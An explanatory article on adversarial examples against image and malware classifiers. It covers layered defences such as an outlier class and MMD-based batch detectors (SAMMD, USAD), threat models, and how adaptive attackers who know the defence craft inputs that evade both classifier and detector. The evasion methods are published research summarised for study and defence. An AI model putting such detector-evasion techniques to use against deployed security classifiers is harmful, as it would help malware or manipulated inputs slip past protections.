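# Attackers who know the defence and combine attack methods to evade a classifier and a statistical detector

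## What are adversarial examples, and what is a layered defence?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed number of classes. It might label a photograph "cat" or "lorry", or an Android application "malware" or "benign". An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make the classifier mislabel it. One response is to add a detector, a second program that flags inputs showing signs of tampering. A classifier combined with one or more detectors forms a layered defence, and an attacker has to get past every layer.

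*Adversarial Examples*, a survey by Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), traces the problem to 2004, when researchers fooled linear spam filters by deliberately changing the text of e-mails. The term "adversarial example" came about ten years later, when researchers discovered that changes so small that a person may not notice them can make deep neural networks fail. Most experiments since then have used images, partly because readers can see how little has changed.

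### How a small change alters the label

A classifier is a function that takes a list of n numbers, the features of the input, and returns one of k labels. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each image has 28 by 28 pixels, so n is 784, and each feature is a pixel's brightness between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the function's parameters to minimise a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the input to increase the loss.

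The attacker's changes to an input must be limited, or an image would become a different image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, formalise this limit as a set of allowed perturbations for each input. The perturbation budget is the size of the largest allowed change, and three ways of measuring it are common. L-infinity is the largest change to any single feature, so a budget of 0.1 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 0.1. L2 is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L0 is the number of changed features, regardless of how much each one changes. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, caution that none of the three matches human perception perfectly. Perception hardly matters for malware, because the features are often yes-or-no facts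 about the program, and the altered program must still do its harm.

A change of 0.1 per pixel can change an image's label because the small effects of all the changes add up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) make this argument with a linear classifier in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and some invented numbers illustrate it. Suppose the classifier multiplies each of the 784 pixels by a weight, adds the results, and returns "7" if the total is positive and "3" if it is negative. Every weight is +0.05 or −0.05, and an image of a 3 has a total of −2. The attacker raises each pixel with a positive weight by 0.1 and lowers each pixel with a negative weight by 0.1. (A real pixel at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction, which this example ignores.) Each change adds 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 to the total, so together they add 3.92. The total rises to +1.92 and the label changes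 to "7".

Random noise of the same size would typically shift the total by only about 0.14, because the contributions would mostly cancel. The attack works because it chooses the direction of all 784 changes correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues show that, in general, an attacker can shift the total by εmn, where ε is the L-infinity budget, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of features. The shift therefore grows with the number of features, even though no single feature changes by more than ε.

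The attacker could also have left most of the image alone. Moving 41 pixels by the full range of 1 adds 41 × 0.05 = 2.05, which is just enough to change the label. Whether this counts as a larger or a smaller change depends on the measure:

| Change to the image | Features changed (L0) | L2 distance | L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 pixels by 0.1 each | 784 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 41 pixels by 1 each | 41 | 6.4 | 1 |

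A budget therefore means little unless the defender states how it is measured. The two changes also alter the data's statistics differently, which affects how easily a detector can find them.

### The attack methods

An attack method is an algorithm that produces adversarial examples. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, extends the 784-pixel move above to neural networks. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives for each feature the direction in which the loss rises, and shifts every feature by ε in that direction:

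x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

In 2014, with ε at 0.25, this single step made a simple MNIST classifier mislabel 99.9% of the test images. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and moves the result back within the budget whenever a step leaves it. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from many random points within the budget, found that the runs ended at very similar losses, and conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone will do much better than PGD.

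The Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA) changes only a few features. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) compute how strongly each feature affects each of the classifier's outputs, then pick the features that raise the score of a chosen wrong class while lowering the scores of the others. On MNIST, their algorithm changes two pixels at a time, recomputes, and stops when the classifier outputs the chosen class or the number of changed pixels reaches a cap. It reached the chosen class in 97% of cases and changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 of 784.

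The Carlini–Wagner attack uses optimisation to search for an input that is close to the original and receives the wrong label, combining both aims in a single objective. It has separate versions for L0, L2 and L-infinity distances. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks designed so that evaluators have no settings to tune. Two of the four are variants of PGD, and the score is the worst case for the defender over all four.

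FGSM and PGD, in their usual L-infinity form, change nearly every feature slightly. JSMA and the L0 version of Carlini–Wagner change a few features a lot, while the L2 and L-infinity versions of Carlini–Wagner tend to spread the change out. On yes-or-no malware features, FGSM produces fractional values that no real program could have, so a detector can easily spot them.

### Detectors for single inputs and for batches

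A per-input detector accepts or rejects each input separately, so it can block an adversarial image before anyone acts on its label. A batch detector tests a group of inputs together, so it can flag the group as suspicious but cannot identify which inputs are adversarial.

Batch detectors usually use a two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a defender who keeps a reference set of clean inputs and a queue of recent incoming ones. Whenever the queue reaches the batch size, m, the defender measures how much the batch differs from the reference set and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. The measure is most often an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). MMD is the distance between the averages of the two distributions in a feature space defined by a kernel, a function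 that scores how similar two inputs are.

Two rates describe how well any such test works. The false-positive rate is the share of clean batches that the test wrongly flags (for a per-input detector, the share of clean inputs). Test power is the probability that the test flags a batch that contains adversarial examples. A defender who accepts a false-positive rate of 5% and tests 1,000 clean batches a day should expect about 50 daily false alarms. A higher threshold would reduce both the false alarms and the power.

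The defender can control the false alarm rate much more firmly than the test's power. To set the threshold, Zhou and colleagues pool the reference set and the batch, reshuffle them many times into two random groups, and record how large the difference between the groups becomes by chance. This keeps false alarms at the chosen rate when the batch really does come from the reference distribution, whatever attacks exist. There is no similar guarantee for power, which depends on the attack, the batch size and the share of the batch that is adversarial. Because the test responds to differences in distribution in general, harmless changes in the incoming data may also set off an alarm, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. The reference set therefore has to resemble what the system receives in ordinary use.

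They see the two kinds of detector as complementary. When the batch detector raises an alarm, the operator can slow traffic from the source or send it to a human reviewer, and a per-input detector can then search the batch for the individual adversarial inputs.

### The two-part defence of Grosse and colleagues

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) proposed an early defence of this kind in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*. They reasoned that a classifier learns approximately what each class looks like from a limited set of training examples. If adversarial examples followed the distribution that the classifier had learned for their true class, the classifier would label them correctly. Because it mislabels them, they must follow some other distribution, and a statistical test with enough data should be able to tell the two distributions apart.

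The first part of the defence is a two-sample test based on MMD. It uses the raw features, before the classifier processes them, so it works with a neural network, a decision tree or any other model. Grosse and colleagues tested it on MNIST, the DREBIN collection of Android applications and a small breast cancer dataset. In most cases, between 10 and 100 adversarial examples were enough for reliable detection.

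Used alone, the statistical test needs a batch of inputs, so some adversarial examples may succeed before it detects an attack, and it does not identify which inputs to discard. Grosse and colleagues judged that this may be unacceptable where security is critical. They tried simple outlier detection on single inputs, including the two-sample test with a batch of one, but many of these methods failed because the inputs had too many features.

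Their second part builds the per-input detector into the classifier. Their MNIST classifier has the usual ten outputs, one for each digit, plus an eleventh, the outlier class, for adversarial examples. The defender first trains an ordinary classifier, then attacks it to produce adversarial examples from the training data, and labels them all "outlier", whichever attack method produced them. The defender then trains a new classifier on a mixture of two thirds clean and one third adversarial inputs.

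The new classifier can put an adversarial example in the outlier class, which counts as detection, or give it its original, correct label, which means the attack has failed. The attacker succeeds only if the classifier assigns a wrong ordinary label. Grosse and colleagues measured how often each outcome occurred by running fresh attacks against the new classifier. On MNIST, the outlier class caught more than 99.7% of FGSM examples at every strength they reported. It caught 83.8% of JSMA examples, and the other 16.2% received a wrong ordinary label. Accuracy on clean images fell slightly, from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%, and the classifier put about 0.5% of clean images in the outlier class.

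The malware results were much weaker. Training with the outlier class did not improve robustness against JSMA on DREBIN, but it raised the average number of features the attacker had to change from 2.3 to 5.8, which Grosse and colleagues count as making the attack harder. The good MNIST results come from attack methods the defender had already used in training, and protection against one method does not always carry over to another.

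If the two parts were combined, the two-sample test would flag suspicious batches in the stream of inputs, and the outlier class would then pick out the suspicious members. An attacker would need inputs that the classifier gives a wrong ordinary label and that don't cause the test to flag the batch. However, Grosse and colleagues evaluated the two parts separately and only expected that combining them would help. They had introduced the test mainly as a tool for studying adversarial examples. Only when they considered placing it in front of a classifier as a defence did they ask whether an attacker who knows about the test could construct adversarial examples that mislead both the classifier and the test.

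## What does the attacker know, and what can the attacker control?

Whether an attacker can get past both a classifier and a statistical test depends on what the attacker knows and controls. Researchers state their assumptions about both in a threat model. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), classifies attacks by criteria that include the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. A threat model for a batch detector needs further assumptions, because the detector's result depends on every input in the batch and the attacker may not have supplied them all.

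### Knowledge of the defence

A static attacker runs an existing attack method, such as PGD, against the classifier without modifying it to evade the detector. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. An attacker who has read the detector's source code but still runs ordinary PGD is static.

Grosse and colleagues use the word more loosely, describing attackers as having adapted if they put FGSM and JSMA examples in the same batch, or hide a few adversarial examples among many clean inputs. These attackers respond to the test but do not optimise any input against it.

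Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-examined ten detectors and considered three attackers for each.

- The zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists. To simulate this attacker, they ran the Carlini–Wagner attack against the undefended classifier and checked how many of the resulting inputs the detector caught.
- The perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detection scheme and all the parameters of the trained detector. Here they wrote a new loss for each detector, which was low only when an input fooled the classifier and also passed the detector.
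- The limited-knowledge attacker knows which scheme the defender uses and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. For this case they trained a copy of the defence on separate data, attacked the copy, and tried the results on the original.

An evaluator does not always need to run all three tests. If an attacker who is unaware of the detector gets past it, a better-informed attacker can repeat the attack. If the perfect-knowledge attacker fails, the limited-knowledge attacker should fail too. The limited-knowledge test is therefore informative only when the unaware attacker fails and the perfect-knowledge attacker succeeds.

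### Access to the model

A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and, by Grosse and colleagues' definition, its training data. This attacker can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the returned label or probabilities. In a presentation, Apostol Vassilev, first author of the NIST taxonomy, also uses the term "gray-box" for attackers between these two. Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge attacker fits this category.

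An attacker may have more access to one layer of the defence than to another. When the detector is a separate program, Carlini and Wagner give their limited-knowledge attacker full access to the classifier and none to the detector, to measure how much security the detector adds. The defender also needs access to the classifier's internal features to use the detector that Zhou and colleagues propose, so the company that runs the model can use it, but a customer who receives only labels cannot.

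An attacker without access to the model can train a substitute, craft inputs that fool it, and send those inputs to the real system. This often works because adversarial examples transfer, meaning an input that fools one model frequently fools another, even if the two have different designs and training data.

Grosse and colleagues tried such transfer attacks on their outlier class, the extra output that labels an input as adversarial. They gave the attacker the defender's training data and compared two substitutes, an ordinary classifier and one with an outlier class. On the DREBIN malware data, 0.8% of the JSMA examples made on the ordinary substitute received a wrong ordinary label, compared with 35.8% of those made on the substitute with an outlier class. This increase came from knowing the defence's design, without seeing its parameters. On MNIST, the same knowledge raised the figure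 only from 2.7% to 6.7%, and Grosse and colleagues concluded that the outlier class resists black-box attacks well.

Carlini and Wagner reached the opposite conclusion about the same defence on MNIST, using a stronger attack. They gave half the training data to the attacker and half to the defender. Adversarial examples made on the attacker's model also fooled the defender's model 98% of the time. The changes were much larger than a white-box attacker needs, with an average L2 distance of 5.3 instead of 2.26. But the attacker needed 5.1 even when neither model had an outlier class, so nearly all of the increase came from not having access to the defender's model, and the outlier class added about 4%. They remark elsewhere that people begin to notice changes to MNIST digits at a distance of about 3.8, so a person would probably notice these changes.

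### The perturbation budget and the goal

Some evaluators fix the perturbation budget and count how often the attack succeeds within it. Carlini and Wagner instead set no cap, search for the closest adversarial example, and report its average distance from the original. Under their approach, a success rate of 100% means little without that distance.

A larger budget makes it easier to fool the classifier, but also makes a static attack easier to detect. Zhou and colleagues ran PGD on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They tested batches of 50 adversarial examples with SAMMD, a 2021 test that applies MMD to the classifier's internal features. SAMMD's power rose from 19% at an L-infinity budget of 1/255 to 99% at 8/255.

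An adaptive attacker can use the extra budget to evade the detector as well as fool the classifier. *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* (Kaya, Zafar and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack that makes a whole batch resemble clean data, and tests it on a classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist adversarial examples. Raising the budget from 0.03 to 0.07 increased the share of inputs that fooled the classifier from 42% to 82%. The share of 300-input batches that the detector SAMMD flagged rose only from 37% to 46%. With ordinary PGD examples, SAMMD had flagged every batch even at the smaller budget.

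The attacker may want the classifier to output any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). The targeted goal is stricter, since every targeted success is also an untargeted one. Carlini and Wagner study only targeted attacks, and Kaya and colleagues pick the target label at random. For malware the two goals are the same, because "benign" is the only wrong label.

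### Control over the batch

How much of a batch the attacker supplies depends partly on how the defender groups the traffic. One attacker can fill a whole batch if the defender tests each customer's inputs separately, but only a fraction of it if the defender pools many customers' inputs, because the rest are other people's clean inputs. Carlini and Wagner point out that Grosse and colleagues, in the basic form of their test, assume each batch is all adversarial or all clean. Kaya and colleagues also assume this, and concede that it makes batch detectors less practical. Zhou and colleagues allow an unknown mixture of adversarial and clean inputs.

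It also matters whether the attacker crafts the inputs together. An attacker who makes each adversarial example separately can't control what they look like as a group. Kaya and colleagues show this with an older attack that moves each input's internal features close to those of one clean image. The attack works well against per-input detectors, but when Kaya and colleagues tested the features at each layer, they detected more than 60% of batches of 100 at most layers. Their own attack alters 250 inputs at once and reduces the MMD between the group and clean images at every layer. The test flagged no more than 3% of batches of 100 at any layer. An attacker who works this way must prepare the whole group before sending it, and cannot plan for the clean inputs other people will add.

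An attacker who also knew the batch size and when each batch began could optimise the group of inputs that the defender was going to test together, or put only a few adversarial examples in each batch. None of the three evaluations assumes that the attacker knows this much. Grosse, Kaya and Zhou and their colleagues draw their test batches at random from a larger pool of adversarial examples, so the attacker does not know which inputs the defender will test together.

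An attacker who has the defender's clean reference set can compute the test statistic exactly. Without that set, the attacker can substitute clean data from a similar source. In Kaya and colleagues' work, the attacker samples three such "guide sets" and averages over them so that the attack does not overfit to any one set.

Keeping the threshold secret adds little protection if the attacker has the reference set. The attacker can guess the false-positive rate and recalculate the threshold by the same reshuffling that the defender uses. Kaya's and Zhou's attacks both reduce the measured difference from clean data while fooling the classifier, and neither includes the threshold in its objective.

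| Assumption | Grosse and colleagues, 2017 | Kaya and colleagues, 2022 | Zhou and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to the batch test | Existing attack methods, mixed together or padded with clean inputs | Reduces MMD from clean images at every layer | Reduces the detector's own statistic |
| Access in the main attack | White-box access to the classifier | White-box access to the classifier | White-box access to the classifier and the detector |
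| Contents of the batch | All adversarial, or mixed with clean inputs | All adversarial | All adversarial, or 20–80% clean with ordinary PGD |
| Crafting | Each input separately | 250 inputs together | The whole set together |
| Clean data in the attack's objective | None | Guide sets that the attacker samples | The original images before alteration |
| Budget (L-infinity) | 0.275 for FGSM on MNIST; JSMA limits the number of pixels instead | 0.03 | 4/255, about 0.016 |
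| Goal | Any error (FGSM) or a chosen label (JSMA) | A chosen label | Any error |

In these experiments, some attackers hide among clean inputs and others fill the whole batch themselves and optimise against the test, but none both hides and optimises. An attacker who did both would presumably be harder to catch, but these comparisons do not measure by how much.

### How the attacker's knowledge changes the verdict

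The ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested came from seven papers, and all had looked promising in their original evaluations. Six were much less effective against the zero-knowledge attacker than researchers had believed. One of the six was the MMD test of Grosse and colleagues, which failed to flag a set of 100 Carlini–Wagner examples on MNIST. An evaluator who tested only against this attacker could still have recommended the other four.

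None of the ten defences withstood the perfect-knowledge attacker. Five gave no increase in robustness, three gave a slight increase, and two helped only on simple datasets. After training on Carlini–Wagner examples, the outlier class caught 98.5% of new ones aimed at the undefended classifier. But Carlini and Wagner then aimed the same attack at the defended classifier and succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than before.

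A detector is "broken" here if the attacker can get past it with changes that are still small. Some detectors did make evasion harder. One of them runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary. On CIFAR-10, the attacker had to make changes about five times as large to get past it, though they were still imperceptible. Carlini and Wagner call it the only one of the ten defences that they did not break completely.

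More recent results also depend on the attacker's knowledge, though the reversal is not always so complete. Zhou and colleagues' simplest statistic compares how widely the classifier's features spread in the batch and in the reference set. With batches of ten inputs, it caught every batch of ordinary PGD examples but only 18.6% of batches from an attacker who optimised against it. Their full detector adds a second statistic, which measures how the features respond to random noise. Its power fell from 100% to 81.8% and returned to 100% with batches of 30. The attacker may not have been the strongest possible, since Zhou and colleagues list five optimisation steps for their iterative attacks, while Kaya and colleagues use 200.

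### Why evaluators assume full knowledge

Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone who proposes a detector should show that an attacker who knows about it cannot evade it. They argue that a defence which withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand attackers who know less. Grosse and colleagues give the same reason for considering white-box attackers. This reasoning holds only if the evaluator has found a good attack. Carlini and Wagner report that the most obvious loss function often made a detector look much stronger than it was, so a failed attack may show only that the attack was weak.

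Critics can object that real attackers rarely have this much information. A company that offers a classifier over the internet need not publish its parameters, its detector or its reference set. Grosse and colleagues admit that their attacks may not be practical against some systems, and Kaya and colleagues describe transfer attacks as more practical because they require fewer assumptions. A detector might therefore fail a test that assumes full knowledge, yet stop most of the people who try to evade it.

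Those who defend the practice can reply that partial knowledge is often enough. Carlini and Wagner's transfer attack on the outlier class succeeded 98% of the time, though with larger changes. Another of their ten detectors estimates how close an input's internal features lie to those of training examples with the same label. An attacker with only 5% of the training data, none of which the defender had used, evaded it with changes no larger than those of a fully informed attacker. The attacker may not need to know which statistic the defender has chosen. Kaya and colleagues designed their attack to reduce MMD, then tried it against a different two-sample test, which trains a second classifier to tell the batch from clean data. This test flagged at most 6% of batches of 300, compared with 7% for the MMD test.

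This reply is less convincing for batch detectors when the attacker does not have the classifier. Kaya and colleagues made adversarial examples on one CIFAR-10 network and sent them to a second network of the same design. The share that fooled the classifier dropped from 97% to 46%, and the highest detection rate at any layer, with batches of 100, rose from 3% to 84%. With batches of 50, the detection rate was only 19%, so the attacker's ignorance helped the defender mainly when the batch was large. They expect methods designed to improve transfer to strengthen the attack, and the defender loses this advantage altogether if the classifier's parameters leak.

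## How does a statistical test detect a batch of attacks, and how large must the batch be?

A statistical test detects a batch of attacks by measuring how much the batch differs from clean data and checking whether chance alone could produce that difference. Random variation averages out as the batch grows, so larger batches reveal subtler attacks. The batch size needed also depends heavily on what the test measures. Against the same attack and photographs, a test from 2021 misses about one in six batches of 50, while a test from 2026 catches every batch of ten.

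### A one-dimensional example

Suppose a defender summarises each input as a single number, and that for clean inputs these numbers follow a bell curve with a known mean and standard deviation. An attack raises the mean by 0.3 standard deviations. The defender cannot detect this shift from one input, because clean inputs routinely differ from each other by far more. The average of m inputs has a standard deviation only 1/√m times as large. For a batch of 69, that is about 0.12 of the original standard deviation, so the shift is about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the average, which is large enough to notice.

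To keep the false-positive rate at 5%, the defender raises an alarm when the batch average lies more than 1.645 of these smaller standard deviations above the clean mean. (This is a one-sided test, since it ignores decreases.) If the attack shifts the mean by δ standard deviations, the power is

power = Φ(δ√m − 1.645)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With δ at 0.3, a batch of 10 gives a power of 24%, a batch of 50 gives 68%, and a batch of 69 gives 80%. If the attacker halves the shift to 0.15, the test catches only about a third of batches of 69. Getting back to 80% takes 275 inputs, four times as many, because δ and √m enter the formula as a product.

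These figures assume that the defender knows the clean mean exactly. In practice, the defender estimates it from a reference set of r clean inputs, which adds noise. The test then depends on the effective sample size, rm/(r + m), where m is the batch size. Zhou and colleagues also use this quantity. With 1,000 clean inputs, the batch of 69 has to grow only to 74, but with 100 it has to grow to 220. The effective sample size can never exceed r, so a defender with a small reference set gains little by waiting for more traffic. With 100 clean inputs, no batch is large enough to detect the smaller shift, which requires an effective sample size of 275.

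### Measuring the difference with MMD

An image has hundreds or thousands of features, and an attack may barely move the average of any one of them. MMD replaces the single number with a comparison of similarities. The defender chooses a kernel k, usually the Gaussian kernel

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / b²)

which equals 1 when two inputs are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth, b, sets how quickly the similarity falls with distance.

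If x and x′ are two clean inputs and y and y′ are two inputs from the incoming traffic, the squared MMD is

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where E means the average over all such pairs. Suppose two clean inputs have an average similarity of 0.8, two incoming inputs 0.7, and a clean input and an incoming one 0.6. Then MMD² is 0.8 + 0.7 − 1.2 = 0.3. If the traffic were clean, all three averages would be equal and MMD² would be zero. With a Gaussian kernel the reverse also holds, so MMD² is zero only when the two distributions are identical. In principle, then, the test can detect any difference at all.

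The defender has only samples, so the usual estimator replaces each E with an average over the available pairs. It leaves out pairs that match an input with itself, because they would always score 1 and inflate the result. This makes the estimate correct on average, but it varies from batch to batch and can fall slightly below zero. The defender therefore needs a threshold to distinguish a real difference from this variation.

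### Setting the threshold by reshuffling

No simple formula gives the range of MMD values that clean batches produce, so the defender finds it with a permutation test:

1. Compute MMD² for the real reference set and the real batch.
2. Pool all r + m inputs, shuffle them, and deal them into two new groups of r and m. Compute MMD² for these groups.
3. Repeat the second step many times. Zhou and colleagues use 100 reshuffles.
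4. Count the reshuffled values that are at least as large as the real one. Add one to this count and one to the number of reshuffles, and divide the first by the second. The result is the p-value.
5. Raise an alarm if the p-value is no higher than the accepted false-positive rate.

If 3 of 99 reshuffled values are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 4/100, and a defender who accepts 5% false positives raises an alarm. With fewer than 19 reshuffles, the p-value would always exceed 5%, so the defender would never raise an alarm.

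A clean batch comes from the same source as the reference set, so the real split into "reference" and "batch" is equivalent to a random one. Its value is equally likely to take any rank among the values from the random splits, so it lands in the top 5% at most 5% of the time. This holds for any statistic if the inputs are independent of one another, so a defender can replace MMD with another statistic and keep the same control over false alarms.

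### What determines the power

For large samples, there is a standard approximation to the power of the MMD test. Take a reference set and a batch of the same size, m. When the batch is adversarial, the estimate roughly follows a bell curve centred on the true MMD², with a standard deviation of σ/√m. When the batch is clean, the estimate varies around zero by an amount proportional to 1/m, so the threshold is about c/m. The probability that an adversarial batch exceeds the threshold is then

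power ≈ Φ( √m · MMD² / σ − c / (√m · σ) )

- **MMD²** is the true squared distance between clean and adversarial inputs under the chosen kernel. A stronger attack or a better kernel raises it.
- **σ** describes how much the estimate varies between adversarial batches. It also depends on the kernel.
- **c** sets the threshold. It rises when the defender accepts fewer false alarms.
- **m** helps twice, because a larger batch increases the first term and shrinks the second.

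With invented values of 0.05 for MMD², 0.2 for σ and 1 for c, the power is 21% for a batch of 10, 60% for a batch of 25 and 86% for a batch of 50. The approximation is least reliable for small batches, where the estimate does not yet follow a bell curve.

Zhou and colleagues derive a related bound for their own statistics. The probability of missing an attack falls roughly exponentially with the effective sample size multiplied by Δ², where Δ is the difference in the property the statistic measures. Halving Δ quadruples the number of inputs the test needs, as in the one-dimensional example. If the attack leaves that property unchanged, Δ is zero and no batch is large enough for the test to detect the attack.

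### The first batch sizes

Grosse and colleagues applied a Gaussian kernel to the raw features and used 10,000 resamplings to set the threshold at 5%. They first measured MMD on sets of 1,000 MNIST images. Clean test images scored 0.105 against the training images. This figure is above zero partly because they used a biased estimator. FGSM at a budget of 0.275 raised the score to 0.603, whereas JSMA, which changed about 20 pixels per image, raised it only to 0.14.

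They also attacked decision trees, which classify an input through a series of conditions on single features. The attack finds the nearest route to a different label and changes only the features that decide it, on average one pixel per image. The MMD score was 0.1, slightly below the clean baseline. Mirroring clean images gave 0.306, more than FGSM at a budget of 0.07. A large MMD therefore shows only that the images have changed, which can happen without an attack.

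Grosse and colleagues then ran the test 200 times at each batch size, with every batch wholly adversarial. They recorded the smallest size at which all 200 runs raised an alarm:

| Dataset | FGSM | JSMA | Attack on a support vector machine | Attack on a decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 50 | 100 | 10 | Not reached at 500 |
| DREBIN (Android applications) | 50 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
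| MicroRNA (breast cancer) | 50 | 10 | No result | 50 |

In these experiments, the support vector machine is a classifier that separates classes with a flat boundary. The attack on it moves the input straight across that boundary and, like FGSM, changes many features. Requiring 200 alarms out of 200 is much stricter than requiring 80% power, so a defender who tolerates some misses could use smaller batches. On DREBIN, the results for FGSM and the support vector machine attack overstate how well the test detects attacks, because both attacks leave fractional values in yes-or-no features.

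Grosse and colleagues tried to reduce the batch size by comparing inputs with clean examples of a single class, which cut the requirement for JSMA on MNIST from 100 inputs to 50. Inputs can be grouped by their original class or by the class the classifier assigned. In practice, a defender can use only the assigned class, since knowing the original class would mean already knowing the right answer. The paper is inconsistent about which grouping works better. The text favours the assigned class, but in the results table the improvement for JSMA appears under the original class. In that table, grouping by assigned class still requires 100 inputs for JSMA and fails on the decision-tree attack.

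### Why the test missed stronger attacks

The Carlini–Wagner attack evaded this test on MNIST with a batch of 100, the largest size in the table above. One likely reason is that it makes smaller changes to the images. FGSM at a budget of 0.275 can move an MNIST image by an L2 distance of up to 7.7, while Carlini and Wagner needed an average of only 2.05 to fool an undefended MNIST classifier. In a later note to their paper, Grosse and colleagues accepted that optimisation-based attacks defeat their approach, though these attacks require more computation.

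In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) confirmed the failure on CIFAR-10, where the test with a Gaussian kernel did not detect adversarial examples from six attack methods, including FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack and Carlini–Wagner. They rejected the apparent implication that adversarial images might follow the same distribution as clean ones, and argued that the earlier work had missed three factors.

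The first is the kernel. A Gaussian kernel on raw pixels compares the brightness at matching positions, so it can give a low similarity score to two photographs of the same kind of object. It also weights every part of the image equally, including the parts the attack leaves unchanged, so the test needs many inputs to detect the difference. Gao and colleagues instead compare semantic features, the numbers that a trained classifier computes in one of its last layers. In their plots of these features for CIFAR-10, clean images formed clear clusters by class, and adversarial images lost that structure.

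The second factor is power. The earlier researchers had not chosen the kernel's bandwidth to make attacks easy to detect. Gao and colleagues use two datasets and an approximation like the one above to estimate the power, then adjust the kernel's parameters to maximise it. Even without semantic features, tuning the bandwidth of a Gaussian kernel on raw pixels greatly increased its power in tests with FGSM and with Square, an attack that needs only the classifier's output scores.

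The third factor is dependence between inputs. An attacker might turn one photograph into several adversarial images, which would resemble each other more than independent images do. Gao and colleagues made four adversarial versions of each CIFAR-10 test image and found that, at the largest budget, the dependence score for the resulting set was about 14% higher than for clean images. On dependent data, an ordinary permutation test exceeded its 5% false-positive rate. Shuffling breaks up groups of related images, so the test statistic varies less across shuffles than it would by chance in the original data, and the threshold comes out too low.

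Their remedy is the wild bootstrap, which multiplies each input's contribution to the statistic by a random number instead of shuffling the inputs. Each random number partly repeats the one before it, so neighbouring inputs that are related stay related in the resampled data. In the experiments, this brought the false-positive rate back to normal.

How much this third factor matters depends on the traffic. A false alarm occurs when the test flags a clean batch, so dependence among adversarial inputs alone does not cause one. Related clean inputs might cause false alarms, for example if one user uploaded several near-identical photographs. However, Zhou and colleagues ran a permutation test on video clips of 40 frames each, which are closely related within a video, and reported no false alarms on clean clips. They also reported a detection rate of 81.5% in a trial with 65 videos.

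Gao and colleagues combined the three changes in SAMMD, short for semantic-aware MMD. SAMMD is somewhat less general than MMD, because it needs a neural network to take the features from.

### Detecting attacks with ten inputs

SAMMD still loses power quickly as the batch shrinks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to MMD, which compares where two distributions are centred and is less sensitive to how widely they spread. In their measurements, adversarial batches had a clearly higher variance than clean ones, yet the MMD values of the two groups largely overlapped. Their detector, USAD, therefore replaces MMD with a combination of two other statistics computed from the classifier's features.

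The variance discrepancy compares the spread of a batch with the spread of a reference set of clean inputs. With a Gaussian kernel, the variance V of a set is 1 minus the average similarity between two different inputs, so tightly clustered inputs have a low V. The statistic is the squared difference between the V of the reference set and the V of the batch. If the average similarity is 0.7 in the reference set and 0.6 in the batch, the V values are 0.3 and 0.4, and the statistic is 0.01. Because the difference is squared, a more tightly clustered batch with a V of 0.2 would also give 0.01.

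The perturbation-based covariance discrepancy measures how stable each input's features are under noise. An attack often moves an input only just across the boundary between two classes, where a little noise can greatly change the classifier's features. The defender makes 200 copies of each input, adds slight random noise to each copy, and computes each copy's features. A covariance matrix for each input records how much the features vary and which of them vary together. The test compares the matrices in the batch with those in the reference set, using the same formula as MMD.

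A synthetic experiment by Zhou and colleagues, using a classifier for points in a plane, confirms that the two statistics respond to different properties of the points. When they spread the points out but kept their distance from the classifier's boundary fixed, the variance discrepancy rose from 0.0035 to 0.22 and the covariance discrepancy stayed at zero. When they moved the points towards the boundary without changing the spread, the covariance discrepancy rose from zero to 1.6 and the variance discrepancy hardly changed.

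USAD combines the two statistics into one number. It first measures how they vary together across random splits of clean data, then weights them so that shared information does not count twice. A permutation test sets the threshold.

The next table gives the power of each test against ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 4/255 and a false-positive rate of 5%. Every input in each batch is adversarial and fools the classifier. MMDAgg, MMD-FUSE and MMD-DUAL are general-purpose tests that combine several kernels so that the result does not depend on the choice of a single kernel.

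| Test | m = 10 | m = 20 | m = 30 | m = 40 | m = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 29% | 49% | 65% | 76% | 83% |
| MMDAgg | 34% | 48% | 63% | 82% | 91% |
| MMD-FUSE | 52% | 89% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| MMD-DUAL | 75% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Covariance discrepancy alone | 49% | 83% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
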